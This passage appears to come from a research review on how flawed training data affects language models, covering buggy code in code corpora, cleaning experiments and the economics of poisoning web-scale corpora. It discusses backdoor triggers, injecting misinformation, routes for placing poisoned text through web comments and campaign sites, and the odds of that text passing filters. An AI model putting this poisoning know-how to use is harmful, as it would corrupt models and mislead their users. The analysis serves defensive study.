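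This is roughly what the counting argument would predict. The code before the line is the same in both versions, and few other files contain it, so a single buggy copy can be most of the corpus's evidence about what comes next. The effect shows that models remember particular files, but it gives little evidence about whether they write worse programs elsewhere.

Exposure in training affected the models' preferences for some kinds of bug but not others. For wrong numbers, Mellum preferred the fix in 87 of 118 pairs when only the fix had been in the training data, and in 56 of 158 when only the bug had. For wrong operators, all the models preferred the fix regardless of exposure. For mistakes such as a missing "not", they preferred the bug even when only the fix had been in the data, though the samples were small (Mellum preferred the bug in 18 of 23 pairs). The three sizes of StarCoder2 gave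 almost identical results.

The team also found that two measures, the lowest and the highest probability the model gave to any token in the line, favoured the fix regardless of exposure. They conclude that the models have learned that the fix is better but still write the bug. This seems doubtful, because on the lowest-probability measure StarCoder2 7B favoured the fix in 78% of pairs when it had trained only on the bug and in 68% when it had trained only on the fix. If the measure reflected learned correctness, the second figure should be higher. Line length may explain part of this. A longer line has more chances of containing an improbable token, and the fix was the longer version in 59% of the fix-only pairs but only 48% of the bug-only ones.

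### Lines that programmers once got wrong

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test without checking any training data. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, and seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama, Gemma, StarCoder2 and CodeGen. They gave each model the code before the buggy line and compared the first line it wrote with the bug and with the fix. They counted that line as buggy or correct according to which version it resembled more, or as unrelated if it resembled neither.

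On average, the models each wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and the rest were unrelated. The paper's headline figure is that 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, but its own table gives 415 of 1,043, or about 40%. Averaging the seven models' percentages gives 37%.

| Model | Lines identical to the fix | Lines identical to the bug | Identical copies as a share of buggy lines |
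|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 38% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 57 | 42 | 29% |
| Gemma 7B | 34 | 18 | 15% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31 | 27 | 23% |
| CodeGen 350M | 30 | 26 | 18% |

Six of the seven models reproduced the fix verbatim more often than the bug, the opposite of what Al-Kaswan and colleagues found. StarCoder2 15B was in both studies, so the choice of bugs must account for at least some of the difference. Defects4J is a standard benchmark, and its fixes may be unusually common in training data.

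The even split between correct and buggy lines is not very surprising, because a bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters. If a model writes roughly the right kind of line with no information about the bug, the line will be closer to one version or the other more or less by chance. The split also barely changed when the researchers made the models' output more random. At the least random setting, 157 of the 311 lines Gemma wrote that resembled either version were correct. At the most random setting, 20 of 44 were.

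A second dataset, ConDefects, contains bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4o copied the exact bug in 6% of these cases, compared with 28% on Defects4J, but it still produced correct and buggy code at similar rates (28.5% and 29.9%). Memorization therefore probably explains many of the exact copies on Defects4J, but probably not the similar rates of correct and buggy code.

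The models also did much worse on these lines than on ordinary lines from the same projects. GPT-4 reproduced 30% of the ordinary lines exactly but only 12% of the fixes. Part of that gap arises because each of these lines exists in two versions, one buggy and one fixed. GPT-4 reproduced one or the other in 23% of cases.

### Mistakes that are natural to make

Every pair in these studies comes from a place where a programmer wrote a wrong line plausible enough to get into a project. A model that imitates programmers will tend to make the same mistake there, even if it never trained on that file. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that their models wrote the bug more often than the fix even when neither was in the training data, which suggests that this happens a lot. They acknowledge that bugs may be "natural" in this sense.

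The groups in their table differ not only in exposure but also in how long their bugs lasted. Bugs in the bug-only group survived an average of 14,152 commits, three times as many as those in the "neither" group. A bug that lasts that long is presumably hard to notice, which may also make it easy for a model to write. The lower preference for the fix could come from exposure, from the kind of bug, or from both.

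In the experiments with false facts, researchers decided how many copies of a claim went into the corpus, but in the studies of buggy code, the number of copies of a bug depended on which projects people happened to copy. These studies also had no comparison model trained on the same corpus without the buggy files. Some of the association between exposure to a bug and reproducing it is probably causal, since models do memorise code, but these designs can't measure how much.

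### Adding and removing defective code

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on data quality and generated code, and reports that few vary one property of the data while keeping everything else the same. Nobody seems to have published a pretraining run on code with deliberately planted bugs.

The most relevant experiment in the review removed code that fails to compile from the pretraining data. The architecture, the number of tokens and the rest of the data stayed the same, and the model trained without the broken code wrote correct programs more often. The review doesn't give the size of the improvement. The result is some evidence that defective code does more harm than the text that replaces it. But code that fails to compile is closer to garbled text than to a subtle bug, and the filter would have kept buggy code that compiles, such as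 a loop that stops one item early.

The largest removal experiment, *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), used fine-tuning. The team collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions and scanned them with Semgrep, a program that looks for known bad patterns in code. Semgrep flagged 5.0% of the functions, and another 0.8% had broken syntax. The team fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all the functions and another on the 4.16 million clean ones. Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions.

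Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the second. Broken syntax was only slightly less common in the second copy's functions, at 6.68% compared with 7.13%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the first copy solved 51% and the second 50%, a difference of one or two problems. The untuned model solved 39%.

Most of the flagged faults were not ordinary bugs. Of Semgrep's 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 37 concern correctness, such as changing a list while looping over it. Multiplying the paper's totals by its percentages gives the approximate number of issues of each kind that the two copies produced.

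| Kind of issue | Trained on everything | Trained on clean functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Cleaning the data helped least with correctness faults, the ones closest to real bugs. Only about 0.3% of the training functions had one, so there was little to remove, and the model may have learned such faults in its original pretraining or produced them without having seen examples. Semgrep also doesn't check a function against its intended behavior, so it would not flag most logic errors.

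The experiment suggests that a model picks up bad habits from a modest share of flawed code without getting noticeably worse at solving problems. But the evidence that problem-solving holds up is weak, because with 164 problems a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports a similar effect on habits. Three models wrote code with fewer "smells", meaning signs of poor structure, after fine-tuning on a cleaned Python dataset, and with more after fine-tuning on the original. A smell makes code harder to maintain but doesn't usually make it wrong.

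Some researchers have added bad code to training data on purpose. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on fewer than 700 functions with varying shares of vulnerable code. The more vulnerable functions they included, the more vulnerable code the models wrote. A paper by He and colleagues describes a backdoor in hardware design code, where a trigger made the model write the planted malicious design. Both attacks target a single behaviour, and a program with a security hole can still pass every test of what it is meant to do.

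### Would training on tests correct the habit?

Developers now often train coding models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to a pass. This process doesn't depend on where a mistake came from. If a model had learned from planted code to stop its loops one item early, its programs would repeatedly fail simple tests, and training should remove the habit. None of the studies above tests this directly.

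Guo and colleagues repeated their test with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained partly by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, including programs that passed tests. It wrote 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones, about the same even split as the other models. This is weak evidence that such training fails to reduce bugs. The task asks for one line from the preceding code without stating what the program should do, so a model has little chance to use what the training teaches. The scoring method also tends towards an even split, and Guo and colleagues did not test a version of R1 without the reinforcement learning for comparison.

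Later training can certainly shift a preference for particular bugs. Yang and Lo (2024), in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, fine-tuned CodeGen models with 350 million and 2 billion parameters on known bugs and their fixes. One of the objectives they describe combines the loss on the fixed code with the loss on the buggy code it replaced:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{fix}} + \frac{L_{\text{fix}}}{L_{\text{fix}} + L_{\text{bug}}}\right)$$

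The first term falls as the fix becomes more probable, and the second falls as the bug becomes less probable relative to the fix. Simply maximising the loss on the buggy code didn't work, because the models then wrote neither version. In the best cases, fine-tuning raised the output of fixed code by 108% and cut the output of buggy code by 50%. Earlier work found that models in this family wrote about two bugs for every fix. A model that started at that ratio and achieved both best results at once would end up writing about two fixes for every bug. Fine-tuning the smaller model took five minutes on one graphics processor.

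This training used examples of the right answer, not test results, and it needs a list of known bugs. A developer wouldn't have that list for planted code it hadn't noticed. Training on test results doesn't need the list, but it corrects only what the tests check.

Tests also miss many real bugs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that the bugs in their dataset had already got past the projects' own tests, and perhaps code review. A reward based on tests of similar quality would let the same mistakes through. In one example from Improta and colleagues, both fine-tuned models wrote a working function to turn a listing number into a hash, a fixed-length code, but the model trained on unfiltered data used MD5, an outdated, insecure method. Both functions would have passed a test that checked only whether they returned a hash.

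## The cost of producing, placing and checking text

Nobody has measured how much general harm a fluent false token does, so the cost of producing, placing and checking such text matters. Even a weak poison could do damage if people could make and place enough of it, and even a strong one would be a small problem if developers could find it cheaply. Prices change so fast that only orders of magnitude are worth comparing. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that a million output tokens from OpenAI's small model Luna cost 6 US dollars in June 2026 and 1.20 dollars by the end of July. The next version launched in September at 0.50 dollars.

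### Writing the text

Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes Alber and colleagues as saying that the 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation in their lowest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, cost 5 dollars to generate. TechSpot quotes their estimate that poisoning the same share of the 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under 100 dollars. Both figures work out at about a quarter of a cent per article, or 5 dollars per million tokens.

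That money buys a change in a model's answers on one subject. Lowering the model's general quality would take far more text. The lowest dose of gibberish that Ru and colleagues tried was 1%, which is 150 billion tokens in a corpus the size of FineWeb (15 trillion tokens). Generating that much text with Luna would cost 75,000 dollars at 0.50 dollars per million output tokens, a price that Franzen confirms in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). At the top of the market, it would cost 6 million dollars with OpenAI's November flagship, which is priced at 40 dollars per million according to *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), a report by the Brazilian news outlet Exame.

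These totals rise by a fifth, at either price, if the model reads as much source text as it writes. Providers usually also charge for the reasoning that some models do before answering, which can multiply the bill. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a half-price rate for large batches of work on Anthropic's flagship, whose normal price matches OpenAI's. Small open models cost less than Luna.

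Volume is not much of an obstacle either. Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours, according to Tangermann. At that pace, 150 billion tokens would take about five and a half years, but developers generate text on a much larger scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion machine-written tokens for one model's pretraining, more than fifty times as many.

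### Subtle errors and crude ones

The best evidence suggests that many subtle errors can be produced without an expensive model. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, examined 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. The errors had got past professional editors, and most were small. Of the 234, 121 concerned a wrong word, 79 a wrong number and only 30 a whole phrase.

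The team then imitated such errors by automatically swapping single words and numbers in about 1,100 newspaper texts. Only 30 of the altered texts contained no error, and another 75 had awkward grammar or an implausible word that revealed the change. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, found 39% of the errors. Single false facts are therefore easy to produce, and they are hard to spot because the surrounding text is true.

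A stronger model probably matters more when an error has to fit with a lot of other text. In a long proof with one bad step, the later steps must follow from it. A faulty program has to run, and several pages supporting one false claim must agree on details. Even so, a simple program can produce some of this text, as Krestnikov's did when it wrote thousands of wrong algebra solutions that followed a single rule. The low price is the better estimate for false facts and routine exercises, and the high price is closer to an upper limit for connected reasoning.

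### Getting it into a corpus

Graf and colleagues simulated how web comments end up in training corpora and estimated that an attempt on a random crawled page succeeds 0.13% of the time. One surviving comment therefore takes about 770 attempts on average, and the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to install a trigger would take roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to a million attempts and think that automated commenting could manage this. They don't estimate what it would cost.

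This route adds far too little text for indiscriminate poisoning. Someone who tried every page in the crawl would reach 0.13% of them and add only about 50 tokens to each. Assuming 1,000 tokens per page, the planted text would make up 5% of each page reached and 0.0065% of all tokens.

That figure may be too low, because 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled, and a corpus keeps only a small part of them. If the filters treat pages with comments like any others, planted comments could appear on up to 2.4% of the remaining pages (3.4% with comments, times the 71.9% of comments that survive extraction) and make up about 0.12% of the tokens. The gibberish experiments that produced small but measurable damage used doses of 5% to 20%, which is 40 to 170 times as much.

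A campaign with its own or cooperating websites, such as Poison Fountain, can fill whole pages. At 1,000 tokens a page, 150 billion tokens would take 150 million pages. The 104 snapshots used for Olmo 3 average 2.4 billion documents each, so even if the filters removed nothing, the campaign would need about 6% as many pages as an average snapshot has documents.

Filters would remove much of the planted text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the filters. At that rate, getting 150 billion tokens through would require writing 2.7 trillion, which would cost 1.4 million dollars at the low price and 109 million at the high one. Clean pages written for the attack would probably pass more often than ordinary pages with planted comments. But a developer who notices the campaign can remove a whole website by adding one address to a blocklist.

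The same amount of false text has much more effect in a language with little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that models for such languages may be easier to poison. They suspect the same of models with public data pipelines, because outsiders can study the filters.

### The price of reading everything

Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 GPU hours to score FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens for educational value. (GPUs are the processors that developers use to train and run models.) At an assumed rental price of 2.50 dollars an hour, that is 15,000 dollars, or a tenth of a cent per million tokens. Their classifier doesn't check facts, however. A language model might, but it would cost a hundred times as much to run, even at Luna's price of 0.10 dollars per million tokens read. Astra costs 8 dollars per million tokens read.

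The cost of checking also depends on how much the checker writes. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of data for post-training, reports the costs of writing and judging data for two tasks. For one task, a small model wrote the data for 15.56 dollars and a larger model judged it for 1,052.67. For the other, writing cost 12.64 dollars and judging cost 2,111.78. Judging cost 68 and 167 times as much as writing, partly because the judge was a more expensive model and partly because it wrote between 1 and 1.4 tokens for every token it read. The judge assessed answers and summaries and did not verify facts, but careful fact-checking would presumably need at least as much reasoning.

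The table gives the cost in dollars of checking either all of FineWeb or only the 1.3 trillion tokens that the educational classifier kept.

| What the checker does | Low price (Luna) | High price (Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 1.3 trillion tokens, answers in a word per page | 130,000 | 10 million |
| Reads 1.3 trillion tokens, writes as much as it reads | 780,000 | 62 million |
| Reads 15 trillion tokens, answers in a word per page | 1.5 million | 120 million |
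| Reads 15 trillion tokens, writes as much as it reads | 9 million | 720 million |

AI companies rarely publish what a frontier training run costs, but a smaller run can be scaled up. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 6,300 GPU hours to train a model of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Training cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model of 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about

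$$6{,}300 \times \frac{400}{3} \times \frac{15}{0.5} \approx 25 \text{ million GPU hours}$$

At 2.50 dollars an hour, that is 63 million dollars, not counting failed runs and staff. The largest runs of 2026 may well cost several times more.

Having Luna check the 1.3 trillion tokens would add about 1% or less to that training cost, while having Astra reason about every page would double it. A developer could easily afford the cheap check, so the decision depends on whether it finds enough errors to be worth running.

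### How many errors a checker finds

Web pipelines mostly don't check for false statements. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) acknowledges that its filters may retain misinformation because they don't verify facts. JD.com's pipeline does score accuracy, but its error rates are unpublished, so evidence of how well such scoring works has to come from tests on other kinds of text.

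The best result comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Alber and colleagues built a checker around a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It picks out medical terms and compares the claims made about them with the database. The checker caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those two figures imply a precision of

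$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{2 \times 0.919 - 0.857} \approx 80\%$$

so about one in five flagged passages was harmless. (A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit the other two numbers.)

This checker screens what a finished model writes, which is a much smaller job than screening the text it trains on. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says the checker runs in near-real time on consumer hardware. Someone could use a similar checker on medical web pages, but it could only check relationships that are in its database. Most subjects have no comparable database. Very new findings would also look false until somebody added them.

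A general-purpose model can check text on any subject, though less reliably. Iwamoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 their altered newspaper texts with no reference material. When it marked individual words, 79% of the marked words were real errors, but it found only 39% of the errors. When it picked out whole sentences, it found 46% of the errors, but only 42% of the sentences it picked contained one. It did best on wrong units or magnitudes and on errors that contradicted the surrounding text. It did much worse on errors that took outside knowledge to spot, which were the majority. Its word-level F1 was 52% on the altered texts but 17% on 147 real corrections from the newspaper.

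Smaller models did far worse. Without extra training, two models that the team lists at 8 billion parameters found 6% and 9% of the errors. After training on the task, they found 29% and 21%, but about half the words they marked were not errors. This is a problem for developers who want the model that rewrites their web pages to check facts too. *It's All Training* cites evidence that making a rewriting model larger than about 3 billion parameters brings diminishing returns, so the most efficient size for rewriting is probably too small to know many facts.

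GPT-5.4 is already several releases old, the test was in Japanese, and a checker that could search for evidence would do better at a higher price. Still, the results can be used for a rough calculation of what checking a corpus would do. If each text contained one error, the word-level figures imply about 10 false alarms per 100 texts. Suppose that 1% of pages contain one planted error and that a developer deletes every page the checker flags. The share of deleted pages that are really poisoned is then

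$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.39}{0.01 \times 0.39 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 4\%$$

The developer would delete about a tenth of the good pages, and the share of poisoned pages would fall only from 1% to 0.7%. Precision drops from 79% to 4% because nearly every text in the test contained an error, while only 1% of the pages in this example are poisoned. Some of the other deleted pages would contain ordinary mistakes that nobody planted, and the calculation doesn't count the benefit of removing them.

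This filtering could easily do more harm than good to general quality. In the small runs by Guo and colleagues, training on a tenth less clean text raised loss by about 0.5%. If planted tokens are about as harmful as gibberish, removing 39% of a 1% dose would lower loss by about 0.04%. The trade-off is better for a developer with more clean text than it can use, since it can lose some without harm. A developer could also have the checker flag only its most confident cases, or correct the flagged sentence and keep the page.

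The deleted tenth would probably be concentrated on obscure subjects and recent events, because a model that lacks a fact can't distinguish a true page about it from a false one. The corpus already has few correct documents on those subjects. Fiction, satire and pages that quote a false claim to refute it would also be at risk of deletion.

Pages with many errors are easier to detect. If a checker has a 39% chance of detecting each error, independently of the others, it has a 92% chance of detecting at least one on a page with five.

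### Running code and recomputing answers

Checking code and mathematics can take less compute because a computer can do it without knowing any facts. Running a short program takes very little compute compared with having a language model read it. Most of the expense is in deciding what the program should do. A developer needs a test for each function, and a model that writes the tests has to guess the author's intention from the code and the surrounding text.

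False alarms are also common when code is checked by running it. Much of the code on web pages is fragments never meant to run alone, and a correct program can fail because it needs a missing file or an older version of the language. A filter that kept only code that runs and passes a test would throw away much of what people write about programming, including bug reports and their fixes.

A program can check an algebra solution line by line if it can parse the page. But it would also flag solutions that make a mistake and then correct it, and this kind of text improved accuracy in pretraining experiments by Ye and colleagues. Word problems and informal proofs are harder to check because someone has to translate them into a form that a program can evaluate.

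Checking works better on text that the developer produces itself. *It's All Training* describes how the arithmetic in the SYNTH corpus starts from about 3,000 problem templates. A program changes the numbers in each and recomputes the solution. The rest of the corpus also starts from a small source. Almost 80 billion tokens derive from 58,698 articles, mostly from Wikipedia, which total about 80 million tokens. Astra could read all the articles for around $640. This would not catch any errors that the generating model adds, and outsiders can edit Wikipedia. The models trained on SYNTH also lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, so a developer that relies on a small trusted source loses some of the benefits of web text.

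### Which side pays more

At list prices the checker pays more, because it has to read the whole corpus while the poisoner writes only a small part of it. Let $\alpha$ be the poison rate, $s$ the survival rate, and $p_{\text{read}}$ and $p_{\text{write}}$ the prices of checking and writing a token. The size of the corpus cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{cost of checking}}{\text{cost of writing}} = \frac{s \times p_{\text{read}}}{\alpha \times p_{\text{write}}}$$

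If 1% of the text is poison, all of the poison survives, and the same model writes and checks, checking costs 20 times as much as writing when the checker answers in a word and 120 times as much when it writes as much as it reads. If only 5.5% of the poison survives, the ratios fall to about 1 and 7. Assuming the same model for both tasks favors the checker, because a cheap model can write single false facts, while even a strong one misses most of them when checking. If Luna writes, Astra checks and all of the poison survives, the ratio is between 1,600 and 9,600.

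The formula leaves out placement, which is the poisoner's main difficulty. Someone can generate 1% of a web-scale corpus for 75,000 dollars, but they still have to get it past limits on comments or get a crawler to visit 150 million new pages. Developers can make placement harder without judging whether any text is true. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added comments. Website owners can require accounts and limit how fast people post. These measures cost little, but some of them discard good text too, since people often explain things to each other in comments and forums.

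The two sides also have very different budgets. For the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, running Luna over all 15 trillion tokens would add about 2% to the cost of training, and developers who share a cleaned corpus could split that cost. Smaller developers are worse off, because a smaller model is cheaper to train but its corpus is no cheaper to check. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports 790 GPU hours, or about 2,000 dollars, to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Running Luna over those tokens once would cost 10,000 dollars, five times as much as the training.
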